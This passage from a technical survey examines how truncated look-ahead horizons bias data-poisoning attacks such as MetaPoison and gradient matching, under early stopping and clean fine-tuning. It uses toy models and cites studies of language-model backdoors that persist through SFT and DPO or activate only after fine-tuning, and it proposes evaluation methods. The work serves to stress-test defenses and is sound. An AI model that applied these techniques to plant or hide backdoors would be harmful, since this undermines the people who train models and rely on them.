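Liao and colleagues also tested unlearnable examples, which are images altered so that a network trained on them learns little of use. The attacker edits every image in the training set, by up to 25 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. A ResNet-18 reached 92% accuracy when trained on clean data and 42% when trained on images crafted with the new approximation. Its accuracy was 78% with images from a bilevel method that uses conjugate gradient, and 85% with images from stocBiO, a bilevel method that uses a truncated series. One would expect this order if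 a short series loses important information, but the algorithms also differ in other ways.

The strongest attack was error minimization, which is not a bilevel method. It edits each image so that the network's loss on it is already low, which leaves little to learn from during training. It reduced the ResNet-18's accuracy to 33% and took less than half an hour, compared with 3.8 hours for the best bilevel attack. If an attacker has a good shortcut like this, a more accurate hypergradient may not be worth computing. The same could be true for targeted attacks, where gradient matching is the shortcut. But such a shortcut is designed for one goal and may not help an attacker who also has to get past a particular defense.

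### No experiment isolates the horizon over a wide range

The attacks differ in too many ways to attribute their results to the horizon. The table compares four of them, using the main CIFAR-10 settings for MetaPoison and the ResNet-18 settings for gradient matching.

| | MetaPoison, Huang and colleagues | Gradient matching, Geiping and colleagues | Full unrolling, Muñoz-González and colleagues (as rerun) | Full unrolling, Engstrom and colleagues |
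|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 2 steps | In effect, 1 step | All of training | All of training (about 1,900 or 2,900 steps) |
| Goal | One image mislabeled | One image mislabeled | Lower accuracy | Lower accuracy |
| Data poisoned | 1% | 1% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Limit on edits | 8 per color value, plus a color shift | 16 per color value | None | Any valid image |
| Labels | Unchanged | Unchanged | Flipped | Optimized |
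| Surrogates | 24 partly trained networks, with restarts | One network trained on clean data | One network, always with the same start | A new network for every update |

In the table, the attacks with short horizons have narrow goals and tight limits, while those with long horizons have broad goals and loose limits. Indiscriminate attacks may need a longer horizon, or the longer horizon may be incidental. Separating these explanations would require testing a two-step attack under the conditions that Engstrom and colleagues used, or a full hypergradient under MetaPoison's.

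Newer bilevel work doesn't fill the gap. For example, *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) formulates an attack that trades off damage against the risk of detection, which is a different question from how far ahead the attacker should look.

Yuan and Wu came closest to testing a wide range of horizons. Their poisons differed only in the horizon, and an infinite horizon did the most damage in the long run. However, they relied on a formula for infinitely wide networks and poisoned the entire training set. For ordinary deep networks with a small share of poison, the only comparison that holds the rest of the attack fixed covers horizons from 1 to 12 steps. No such comparison has tested horizons of a few hundred steps or more, where repeated exposures to the same poison start to add up.

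## Does truncation weaken attacks on early-stopped training?

In the attacks discussed so far, the victim trained for a fixed, full-length run. A victim can also stop early, either by training for fewer epochs or by keeping the checkpoint with the best accuracy on held-out data. People usually do this to avoid overfitting, but it also works as a defense if the model learns its normal task faster than it learns from the poisons.

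*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes an attack that adds 100 mislabeled examples to a language model's instruction-tuning data so that the model rates negative texts mentioning James Bond as positive. The attack succeeded 92.8% of the time after ten epochs of training but only 21.4% after two, when validation accuracy was 4.5% lower. Training for all ten epochs at a tenth of the learning rate was a weaker defense, with 29.9% attack success and 8.0% lower accuracy.

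Early stopping reduces $T$, the number of training steps over which poisons can act, but leaves the attacker's horizon $K$ unchanged. This narrows the gap between them, so we expect truncation to weaken the attack less.

### The two-weight example with an earlier finish

In the earlier example with one fast and one slow direction, the two-step attacker put almost all of the budget into the fast direction, while the best poison for full training split it evenly. The table shows each poison's gain if the victim stops sooner. The last column shows the gain of an attacker who knows the stopping time and optimizes for it.

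| Victim stops after | Two-step poison | Evenly split poison | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 300 steps | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.03 |
| 1,000 steps | 1.01 | 1.15 | 1.18 |
| 10,000 steps | 1.01 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

After 100 steps, the fast direction has nearly its full effect, but the slow one has completed only 9.5% of its shift. If training stops there, the two-step poison is within half a percent of the best possible and beats the evenly split poison by 29%. The attacker who planned for full training has optimized over too long a horizon. The evenly split poison doesn't overtake the two-step one until about step 545.

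Early stopping can even make a poison succeed when it would otherwise backfire. The earlier poison with shifts of $+1$ and $-3$, for example, still has a gain of $+0.71$ at step 100.

The example therefore predicts that truncation hardly weakens attacks on victims who stop training very early, and may make them stronger than planning for a full run would. This is less clear with many slow directions, because their small effects add up. With one fast direction and 99 slow ones, the two-step poison gains 1.09 by step 100, the evenly split poison 1.04, and the best possible poison 1.38. The two-step poison thus falls 21% short of the best, compared with about 80% after full training.

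The attack may also fail for reasons unrelated to truncation. In the two-weight example, if the target needs a gain of 1.2, no poison can succeed against a victim who stops within 1,000 steps. Early stopping itself then protects the victim, and optimizing the poison over a longer horizon wouldn't change the result.

### How early is early?

Most victims would stop much later than step 100. When Huang and colleagues tracked training with and without MetaPoison's poisons, validation accuracy leveled off at about 80% after roughly 20,000 steps, or 50 of the 200 epochs. A victim could stop there and lose almost no accuracy, but 20,000 steps is 10,000 times MetaPoison's horizon.

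In the earlier rough calculation for MetaPoison, a direction with curvature 0.001 barely moved in two steps but nearly finished its shift in the full run. It would have completed 86% of that shift by epoch 50. To limit the shift to 8%, the victim would have to stop after about two epochs, which would hurt accuracy. Stopping when accuracy levels off therefore leaves most of the short-horizon problem in place.

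The victim can't tell from validation accuracy when to stop training, either. The accuracy curves looked the same whether Huang and colleagues poisoned none of the data, 0.5% or 5%. Only the adversarial loss on the target bird differed, and the victim can't track that loss without knowing which bird the attacker chose.

The three groups separated gradually, so at least some of the poisons' effect built up over time. In a separate attack with 50 poisons, the network's internal representation of the target moved steadily toward the poison class over the 200 epochs. But Huang and colleagues didn't measure attack success at earlier stopping points, and the adversarial loss on a single image fluctuates a lot, so their curves don't show how much stopping early would protect the network.

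MetaPoison has one advantage against early stopping because its surrogates cover 24 epochs, which is a good match for a victim who stops at around epoch 24.

Gradient matching instead optimizes its poisons at the weights of one trained network, which an early-stopped victim may never reach. Geiping and colleagues measured positive gradient alignment early in training even without poisons, which suggests that stopping very early would prevent much of the poisons' effect. But every victim in the CIFAR-10 experiments trained for the full 40 epochs.

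Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, model how training time limits poisoning in language models. Under a constant push, the weights move a distance proportional to

$$\frac{1-e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda}$$

in a direction with curvature $\lambda$ after training time $T$. This is the two-weight example's formula in continuous time, with a constant push in place of a fixed shift. In this model the poison's influence keeps growing as training reaches flatter directions, but the network learns the clean signal faster than the poison accumulates. This is roughly the condition under which early stopping is a good defense.

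Halder and colleagues also estimate the number of slow directions, using a language model with 168 million parameters. They find a heavy tail with an exponent of about 0.33, which means that training ten times longer only halves the share of directions still unfinished. If that is right, the case with many slow directions is more realistic than the case with one, and slow effects have no natural point of completion. However, the link to real training rests on modeling assumptions, and the theory covers poison that makes a model worse in general rather than targeted attacks.

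### The best poison depends on when the victim stops

Indiscriminate attacks provide the clearest evidence that stopping time changes which poisons work best. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs on each of 25 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, in which every training image was edited. They recorded the final test accuracy and the peak test accuracy during training, which is what a victim with ideal early stopping would get. Lower accuracy is better for the attacker. The table shows six of the 25 poisons.

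| Poison | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial edits, 100 crafting steps | 45.02% | 11.59% |
| Adversarial edits, 250 crafting steps | 57.30% | 8.15% |
| Random colors, 4 patches per image | 24.51% | 11.45% |
| Random colors, one per pixel | 66.58% | 11.64% |
| Low-frequency pattern, 4×4 | 48.59% | 48.59% |
| Low-frequency pattern, 8×8 | 75.96% | 41.54% |

The adversarial edits with 250 crafting steps did the most damage by the end of training, but a victim who stopped at epoch 8 would have had a 57% accurate classifier. The two random-color poisons were almost equally harmful after 100 epochs, yet the victims' peak accuracies differed by 42 percentage points. The 8×8 pattern did more damage than the 4×4 pattern at the end but far less at the peak, the same kind of reversal as in the two-weight example.

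Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that poisons tended to have a lower peak accuracy if the network fitted them quickly. They advise attackers to aim for a low training loss early in training, which amounts to recommending a shorter horizon against victims who may stop early. The low-frequency results also fit with the simple patterns that Yuan and Wu got from short horizons. (The trend isn't perfect, because an even simpler 2×2 pattern had a higher peak than the 4×4 one.)

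None of these poisons came from unrolled training. The 100 and 250 crafting steps edit each image against a fixed network, so they are not direct evidence about $K$. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) also warns against inferring the causes of such accuracy swings from the accuracy numbers alone. A real victim could find the peak only with clean validation data, which may be hard to get if the attacker has poisoned the whole source.

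An attacker can also design poisons to remain effective throughout training. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) introduces MI-UE, which keeps the victim's test accuracy more stable from epoch to epoch than an earlier method does and also lowers it slightly more.

Sometimes the damage is greatest early in training and then fades. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, tried to silence parts of a small digit classifier. Their first attack only reorders the training data, greedily choosing each example by its effect on one layer's weights right after the update. Moving 75 chosen examples to the front lowered accuracy by 1.0 percentage point after the first epoch, 1.7 after the second and 0.7 after the fifth. With 100 examples, accuracy fell by 0.9 points after both the first and the fifth epoch.

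Li and colleagues then created images whose gradients matched those of a deliberately damaged network, and added 200 of them to 60,000 ordinary training images. In most cases, new networks reached only 86–88% accuracy after five epochs, compared with 96% for clean training. But with one set of poisons, all labeled as the digit 6, accuracy stayed at about 86–87% through the fourth epoch, then jumped to 94–95% in the fifth. Another set, with 2,000 images covering all ten digits, lowered accuracy to about 85% after one epoch but had almost no effect by the third. In both cases, a victim who stopped early would have ended up with a worse model than one who kept training.

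These results show that attacks designed for immediate effects can do their damage early, but they are weak evidence for a general pattern. Each condition had only one training run, on an easy dataset, and most of the poisons still did substantial damage after five epochs.

### Poisons that take effect late

Some poisons, by contrast, do little until the network has trained on them many times. In the James Bond attack, the biggest changes came after three to six epochs. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* attributes this to the poisons being outliers, which take longer to learn than ordinary examples.

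A test of a filtering defense supports this explanation. The filter removes the training examples with the highest loss, which are those the model has learned least well. Removing half of the poisons meant discarding 6.3% of the training data when the model had trained for two epochs, but 53.2% when it had trained for six, because by then the model had learned the poisons too.

An attacker using a two-step look-ahead would probably undervalue such poisons, but that matters less if the victim stops training before they take effect. It could matter more if the victim stops somewhat later, such as after five epochs. The model would then train on each poison five times, whereas MetaPoison's look-ahead usually includes only one exposure, so the attacker could still misjudge effects that take three or four exposures to appear.

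The number of exposures to poisons seems to matter in language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports an experiment that trained a Pythia model from different checkpoints on batches made up entirely of poisons. Each checkpoint needed roughly the same number of these batches to reach high attack success. If success depends on the number of exposures, an attacker could make up for fewer epochs by adding more poisons.

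Some attacks keep pace with normal learning. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) poisons the worked reasoning that a model trains on, and finds that attack success rises together with benchmark scores and levels off around the third or fourth epoch. Stopping sooner would therefore reduce the model's useful ability as well as the attack's success. *PoisonedEncoder* (2022) reports a similar tradeoff for image models that learn from unlabeled data, where early stopping made the attack less successful but also lowered accuracy.

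### Short and long horizons under early stopping

In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) come closest to testing a truncated attack against early stopping. They crafted poisoned sentences by unrolling a single training step and averaging over several partly trained models much as MetaPoison does. The sentences never mention the target phrase, such as the title of a James Bond film. With 50 of them in the training data, a sentiment classifier labeled 49% of negative sentences containing that title as positive.

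Training of the victim models in that experiment stopped when validation accuracy peaked, so a one-step horizon was enough for a fairly successful attack on models trained with an ordinary form of early stopping.

Wallace and colleagues then proposed stopping even sooner. They found that attack success rose gradually over training, while validation accuracy rose much faster and then largely leveled off. But they plotted this curve for handwritten poisons that contain the film title, not for their optimized ones. The curve shows that a victim can train a fairly accurate model before a simple attack takes full effect, but not whether one-step poisons act sooner or later than the handwritten ones. They also note that a victim unaware of the attack can't measure its success, and so has no good criterion for how early to stop.

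Nobody seems to have compared short-horizon and long-horizon poisons on victims that stop training early. Yuan and Wu found an advantage for an infinite horizon only in very long simulated training. The prediction that a short horizon barely weakens an attack on a victim that stops very early therefore rests mainly on the two-weight example and on the reversals that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found among poisons made in other ways.

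## Does truncation weaken attacks that must survive fine-tuning?

"Fine-tuning" means two things in work on poisoning. In one setting, the victim takes a network already trained on clean data and fine-tunes it on data containing poisons. Huang and colleagues tested MetaPoison this way, and it reached 100% success with about 25 poisons among 50,000 training images. Victims that train from scratch are much harder to attack, even with 500 poisons. In the fine-tuning test, however, the attacker knew the victim's starting weights, having crafted the poisons on the same pretrained network. The poisons were also present until the end of training.

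In the other setting, someone fine-tunes the network on clean data after it has trained on the poisons, either as a defense or to adapt it to a new task. The poisons' effect must then survive a clean phase that MetaPoison's look-ahead never includes. We expect truncation to weaken the attack more here than under early stopping, because clean fine-tuning adds a stage that works against the poison, while early stopping shortens the poisoned training that a two-step look-ahead ignores.

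### The two-weight example with a clean phase

Suppose the network in the earlier example, with its fast and slow directions, trains on the poisons until both weights reach the shifted minimum. Clean fine-tuning then pulls the weights back to where they started. With the same learning rate of 0.1, the fraction of a shift that remains after $n$ clean steps is

$$(1-0.1h)^n,$$

where $h$ is the curvature. After 100 steps, a fast effect has shrunk to $0.9^{100}\approx0.00003$ of its size, while a slow effect keeps $0.999^{100}\approx0.90$. The table shows the attacker's remaining gain. The last column is for an attacker who knows the length of the clean phase and optimizes for it.

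| Clean steps | Two-step poison | Evenly split poison | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The two-step poison falls 29% short of the best possible gain before fine-tuning and 99% short after 100 clean steps. If the target needs a gain of 0.5, both poisons succeed at first, but only the evenly split one still works after the 100 steps. An evaluator who tried only the two-step poison would conclude that a short clean phase is an excellent defense, even though the evenly split poison, which is an equally small edit, gets past it.

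The collapse is less complete when there are many slow directions. With one fast direction and 99 slow ones, the two-step poison keeps a gain of about 0.94 after 100 clean steps, nearly half of what it had before them. The best poison would keep about 9, so the two-step attacker still achieves only about a tenth of the possible gain.

The prediction also depends on how the attack is truncated. In the two-weight example, gradient matching puts almost its whole budget into the slow direction, so it would keep a gain of 0.90 without simulating any training. Preferring fast directions hurts the two-step attacker, because clean training erases those directions first.

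### Fine-tuning as a defense for image models

Most of the evidence on clean fine-tuning comes from backdoors, which need a trigger in the input, rather than from attacks on a single unmodified photograph. Backdoors also usually aren't optimized through unrolled training. These experiments can therefore show how quickly clean fine-tuning erases poisoning in general, but not how much truncation adds to that effect.

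Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, planted three kinds of backdoor in small image classifiers by poisoning 10% of the training data. Each backdoor initially worked at least 99% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned the models repeatedly on fresh clean images, which they rotated or recolored slightly more each time to imitate gradual changes in real data. All three backdoors faded over the updates, while accuracy on normal images held steady.

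Li and colleagues also prove that enough clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor if the losses are strongly convex. Their bound on the number of steps grows with the share of poisoned data, and large initial learning rates speed up the removal. In the two-weight example, too, a larger shift takes longer to fall below a given threshold. But strong convexity, which the truncation theorem also assumes, rules out flat directions, where a poison would last longest.

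Plain fine-tuning often leaves the backdoor in place. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) found that it removed backdoors well when the victim built on a poisoned encoder (a network that turns images into features), but not always when the poisoned model was a complete classifier. The paper proposes a schedule that includes very high learning rates. The large steps are meant to make the model forget triggers, and the small ones to preserve its useful abilities.

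*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) examined why plain fine-tuning fails to remove backdoors. It fine-tuned backdoored models on all the available clean samples, to rule out a shortage of data as the cause, and the weights often stayed in a region where the backdoor still worked. Fine-tuning minimizes only the loss on clean data, which does little to push the weights out of that region. Moving them away from their starting point helped remove the backdoor. These results are consistent with the idea that backdoors can survive in directions where the clean loss is nearly flat, although the paper doesn't measure curvature directly.

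The choice of clean data also matters. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) reports that backdoor removal methods need good data from the original distribution and do much worse with data from elsewhere. Ideal data was implicit in the example, because the clean phase pulled the weights back to exactly the right minimum.

A low success rate after a defense doesn't mean the poison's effect is gone, either. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, a 2026 paper on models that take both images and text, tested how easily an attacker could restore a backdoor by poisoning the defended model again. After two pruning-based defenses, which remove parts of the network, as few as 50 poisoned samples restored a high success rate. A defense that removes the directions in weight space associated with the backdoor resisted this better.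 *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) also treats leftover backdoors as a threat, because an attacker may be able to reactivate them with carefully altered inputs.

In the two-weight example, the evenly split poison has a gain of 0.26 after 1,000 clean steps. If the target needed a gain of 0.5, the attack would count as a failure, and the success rate alone would not show that it had reached about half the required gain.

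### Poisons from pretraining

Developers routinely train language models on clean data after pretraining them on huge amounts of web text. They usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example conversations and a method such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to favor preferred answers over rejected ones. An attack that poisons web pages has to survive this later training.

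In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then fine-tuned them with SFT and DPO. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after fine-tuning. One made the model produce gibberish when its input contained a trigger, one made it repeat its private prompt, and one biased it toward certain products or false facts. The gibberish attack persisted even when 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.

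The fourth attack was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, but after post-training the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to safety training overwriting the backdoor. They also suggest that their models, which trained on only about 5% of the usual data, may not have been capable enough to learn such a complex behavior. The trigger still often caused the models to produce degenerate text. For most of the attacks, Zhang and colleagues didn't measure success before post-training, because conversational behavior is hard to test at that stage. So we can't tell how much of this attack's failure came from post-training removing the behavior and how much from the models never learning it.

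*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) planted text in public discussions to make models prefer one entity over another. The poisoning shifted pretrained models of different sizes by similar amounts, particularly at higher poisoning rates. After the same instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

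In the smallest model, heavier poisoning also lost a larger share of its effect. With 0.1% poison, the shift toward the favored entity fell from 18.6 to 7.4 percentage points, while with 0.01% it fell from 9.5 to 5.5. A fixed rate of decay, as in the two-weight example, would have left the same fraction of both shifts.

A clean phase can also remove a backdoor from an earlier stage of post-training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that, in models of three sizes, clean DPO deactivated a backdoor planted during SFT. How long a poison lasts probably depends on whether the later data trains against the behavior, which would reconcile this result with the survival of the gibberish attack. Training on ordinary conversations does little to change a model's response to a trigger that never appears in them, whereas safety training targets harmful answers directly.

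The amount of clean training also matters. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* suggests that continued clean training may eventually remove backdoors in some settings, but it didn't test realistic safety training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) notes that earlier pretraining studies all tested what chatbots write, and asks whether a poison can survive agent training and make the agent take a harmful action.

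These results provide little evidence about truncation, because the attackers mostly wrote their poisons by hand or from templates. But since such poisons can persist, an attacker doesn't always need to simulate the clean phase. The secret responses that Bouaziz and colleagues planted with gradient matching would make a better test, but they left robustness to post-training for future work.

### Attacks that plan for the clean phase

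Nearly all attackers who plan for later fine-tuning control the model, not just its data. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, call this model poisoning. The attacker trains a model, possibly with a modified training procedure, and releases the weights. A model poisoner can move the weights directly along slow directions, while a data poisoner needs many exposures to move them that way.

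*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020) was an early attempt to make a backdoor in released weights survive fine-tuning. It treated this as a bilevel problem but analyzed only the first fine-tuning step. To first order, as in gradient matching, that step weakens the backdoor if the gradients of the adversarial loss and the victim's fine-tuning loss point in opposing directions. The attack therefore accounts for clean fine-tuning, but with a horizon of only one step.

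Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, chose a trigger for which the gradients of the backdoor task and the clean task were better aligned, so that clean training would tend to reinforce the backdoor. An ordinary backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 70% after clean fine-tuning on a sentiment task, while theirs stayed at 100%. Attacks can therefore look equally strong before clean fine-tuning and differ a lot afterwards. But Cui and colleagues didn't simulate the fine-tuning, so the gain can't come from a longer horizon.

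*Watch your steps*, a 2025 paper, goes further by simulating the victim's fine-tuning while optimizing the released weights, so that the model behaves normally at first and turns harmful only after fine-tuning. The two-weight example shows how this can happen. Shifts of $-1$ in the fast direction and $+1$ in the slow one cancel out, so the attacker gains nothing at first. After 100 clean steps, the fast effect has gone but the harmful slow one remains, leaving a gain of 0.90. An attacker using a two-step look-ahead would reject this poison, because its score after two steps is about $-0.19$.

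The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that simulating fine-tuning took a lot of compute and that the tests covered only models up to 3 billion parameters. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) applies a similar approach to vision encoders. It gives conditions under which an attack optimized on a simulated fine-tuning run carries over to a similar run by the victim, but says these results don't explain how fine-tuning reactivates the backdoor.

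*Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) is the closest test of whether looking ahead makes an attack last longer. It studies federated learning, in which many users train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages the results. The attacker can occasionally submit an update, after which honest users continue training the model. The standard attack maximizes the backdoor's immediate effect. Wen and colleagues instead simulated several later rounds of honest updates and differentiated through them.

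On CIFAR-10, they submitted 100 malicious updates at random during the first 500 of 2,000 rounds. At the end of training, their backdoor still worked 60% of the time, compared with 20% for the standard attack. The advantage varied by task. On CIFAR-10 with images divided unevenly among users, backdoor accuracy was 74% for their attack and 48% for the standard one, averaged over five runs and all the rounds after the last malicious update. By the same measure, the figures for classifying the sentiment of tweets were only 30% and 27%.

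They also varied how many rounds the attacker simulated ahead. Simulating 9 rounds gave the highest backdoor accuracy at the end of training, although 11 rounds planted the backdoor faster. By default, the attacker's objective summed the loss after every simulated round. Using only the last round's loss made the backdoor slower to take hold but longer-lasting, which is consistent with the early losses favoring effects that soon fade.

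The two-weight example suggests that simulating 9 rounds helped against roughly 1,500 rounds of honest training because a short simulation is enough to show which effects fade quickly. Suppose the attacker can set both weights directly, with a limit on the sum of their squares. (The server in the experiment imposed a similar limit on the size of updates.) Optimizing for the immediate effect gives the even split, which keeps a gain of 0.64 after 100 clean steps. Optimizing for the gain after 9 clean steps raises the gain after 100 steps to 0.84, out of a possible 0.90.

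A data poisoner would need to look further ahead. If we add 9 clean steps to a two-step look-ahead, the resulting poison keeps a gain of only 0.02 after the 100-step clean phase. It takes about 44 clean steps to cancel the advantage that two poisoned steps give the fast direction. With 100 clean steps in the look-ahead, the attacker would choose nearly the best poison for that clean phase. So in this example the attacker needs to simulate enough of the clean phase, but not the whole poisoned run.

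Real data poisoning may not be so simple. Wen and colleagues note that a data poisoner doesn't know the current state of the victim's model and can't adapt the attack during training. A poison's effect after two steps is also small, and a long clean phase could make what remains of it indistinguishable from noise.

### What else could make a poison disappear?

MetaPoison's poisons might well fail after clean fine-tuning, but there doesn't seem to be a published test. If they did fail, truncation would be only one possible explanation:

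- **Catastrophic forgetting.** Networks tend to lose what they learned earlier when new training doesn't reinforce it. The poison's effect might then fade whatever horizon the attacker had used.
- **A high learning rate.** *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (2021) found that backdoor success fell sharply as the fine-tuning learning rate rose, although high rates could also hurt accuracy on clean data. In the two-weight example, cutting the rate tenfold would let the two-step poison keep a gain of 0.38 after 100 clean steps instead of 0.01.
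- **A weak attack from the start.** A poison that barely fools the network before fine-tuning can fail after a small change of any kind.

Truncation matters for attacks that must survive fine-tuning only if clean training erases some effects faster than others and the attacker could have chosen poisons with longer-lasting effects. How long a backdoor lasts can depend on where the network stores it. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) argues that fine-tuning removes backdoors in a language model's higher layers but has little effect on those in its first layers.

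To separate these explanations, an experimenter could craft three sets of poisons with the same images, edit limits and optimizer. One set would use the usual two-step look-ahead, another a much longer look-ahead with no clean phase, and the third a look-ahead that ends with clean steps. The experimenter would then adjust the number of poisons in each set until the attacks were equally strong before fine-tuning, so that a weak start couldn't explain any difference afterward. Both the success rate and the average adversarial loss should match, because two attacks that always succeed can have very different margins.

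All the victims would then go through the same clean fine-tuning, at several learning rates and for several lengths. If forgetting alone explains the decline, the poison sets should weaken at about the same rate. If truncation matters, the two-step poisons should weaken faster than the set crafted with a clean phase, even though they started out equally strong. The set with a long horizon but no clean phase would show whether a longer horizon is enough by itself.

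To test the learning rate separately, the experimenter could compare a few large steps with many small ones that add up to the same total. In the two-weight example, both erase about the same amount as long as the steps aren't too large. So if large steps erased much more in a real network, step size would matter independently of the total.

Running this on small networks looks feasible. Engstrom and colleagues already differentiate through whole training runs, and adding a few hundred clean steps at the end would lengthen those runs only modestly. The clean phase would probably need the same smoothing as the rest of their surrogate's training.

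## How can an evaluator measure and reduce the bias?

When a truncated attack fails, an evaluator can check whether the short horizon weakened it before attributing the failure to the defense. The most direct way is to craft poisons at several horizons and compare them on fully trained victims. With less compute, the evaluator can test whether the truncated hypergradient predicts the result of retraining and whether, on a small model, it points in the same direction as the full hypergradient. In every case, the evaluator should score the attack after the defense's last stage.

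### Vary the horizon and score at the end

MetaPoison compared horizons only up to 12 steps, but its networks train on each poison about once every 400 steps. A more informative sweep would multiply the horizon each time, for example 2, 20, 200 and 2,000 steps, so that the longest horizon covers several exposures to each poison. At each horizon, the evaluator crafts poisons, trains new victims from scratch and plots how often the attack succeeds. The images, edit limits and surrogates should stay the same, but the crafting step size needs retuning at each horizon because a value that suits 2 steps may not suit 2,000.

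The comparison is worth running twice, once with the same number of updates for every horizon, to isolate the effect of the horizon, and once with the same computing time, to show which attack is stronger in practice. Equal computing time matters because a two-step attacker can use the time saved for more updates or surrogates.

The result can change completely depending on where the evaluator scores the attack. The table uses the two-weight example again. Each attacker optimizes the gain at one horizon without planning for any fine-tuning, and the victim then trains fully on the poisons.

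| Attacker's horizon | Gain after full training | Gain after 100 further clean steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 1.01 | 0.010 |
| 12 steps | 1.02 | 0.015 |
| 100 steps | 1.09 | 0.086 |
| 400 steps | 1.26 | 0.28 |
| 2,000 steps | 1.41 | 0.59 |
| Best possible | 1.41 | 0.90 |

Increasing the horizon from 2 steps to 2,000 raises the gain by 40% before fine-tuning and about sixtyfold after it. An evaluator who ran the sweep only on undefended victims would conclude that the horizon hardly matters and then use a nearly useless attack on defended ones. The evaluator should therefore score the attack after every stage of the defense, including fine-tuning, pruning and checkpoint selection. Scoring it just before the last stage as well shows how much that stage contributed.

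A sweep over window lengths can still stop too soon. *Unbiasing Truncated Backpropagation Through Time* (Tallec and Ollivier, 2017) describes a simple system in which one parameter helps at first and hurts later. The system is a row of 23 agents that pass signals to the left, and the goal is to bring the leftmost agent to a target value. The parameter raises the signals of the 10 leftmost agents and lowers those of the other 13, so its total effect is negative, but the negative part arrives last. Truncated gradients had the wrong sign, and the optimization diverged even with windows far longer than the 23 steps a signal needs to cross the row. It converged with a window of 200 steps.

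Sweeps also need many victims. If the true success rate is near 50%, a 5-point difference between two horizons reaches two standard errors only with about 800 independent victims per horizon. Victims that share a target or a set of poisons aren't independent, so testing several targets is better than training many victims for one target. Comparing average adversarial loss should require fewer victims, since the loss measures how close each attack came to succeeding.

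### Does the hypergradient predict retraining?

A hypergradient $h$ predicts that changing the poisons by a small amount $\Delta p$ should change the adversarial loss after retraining by about $h\cdot\Delta p$. To test this, the evaluator can make perhaps 50 small random changes to the poisons, retrain the network for each one, and correlate the predicted changes in loss with the actual ones. All the runs should share the same starting weights and batch order, because run-to-run variance would otherwise hide such small effects.

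Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) ran a similar test in *MAGIC*, but removed training examples instead of editing them. They differentiated exactly through all of training to predict how the loss on a test example would change if a random 1% of the data were missing, then retrained without that data. The rank correlation between predictions and results was 0.96 for a small CIFAR-10 network and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions. Popular approximate methods reached only about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than guessing on Gemma.

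So exact hypergradients can predict retraining very well, at least for small random changes. The predictions got worse when Ilyas and Engstrom removed 20% of the data, because a hypergradient describes a straight line and the true effect curves. Crafting also makes deliberate changes, which may leave the straight-line range sooner than random ones do. An evaluator should therefore test a few steps along the attack's own hypergradient too. (The approximate methods in that comparison don't use short horizons, so the gap between 0.25 and 0.96 doesn't measure truncation.)

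An evaluator can compare how well a short and a full hypergradient predict the results of the same retraining runs. If only the full one predicts well, truncation is probably the problem. If neither does, training may respond too irregularly for any gradient to help. In the two-weight example, the two-step hypergradient's predictions would correlate at 0.71 with the results of full training. With 99 slow directions instead of one, the correlation would be 0.20.

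### Measure the angle on a small model

An evaluator who can compute both hypergradients doesn't need to retrain to compare them. The simplest measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos\theta=\frac{h\cdot h_K}{\|h\|\,\|h_K\|},$$

where $h$ is the full hypergradient and $h_K$ the short one. If the attacker's objective is linear and the budget limits the sum of squared edits, this cosine is exactly the fraction of the best possible gain that the short-horizon attacker achieves. In the two-weight example it is again 0.71, an angle of about 44 degrees.

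MetaPoison limits each color value separately, and its first updates depend almost entirely on signs. Engstrom and colleagues also updated their poisons using only the sign of each entry. For such attacks a better measure is

$$\frac{\sum_i h_i\,\mathrm{sign}(h_{K,i})}{\sum_i |h_i|},$$

which is 1 if every sign is right and close to 0 if the short hypergradient is uninformative. It counts a wrong sign more heavily where the pixel matters more.

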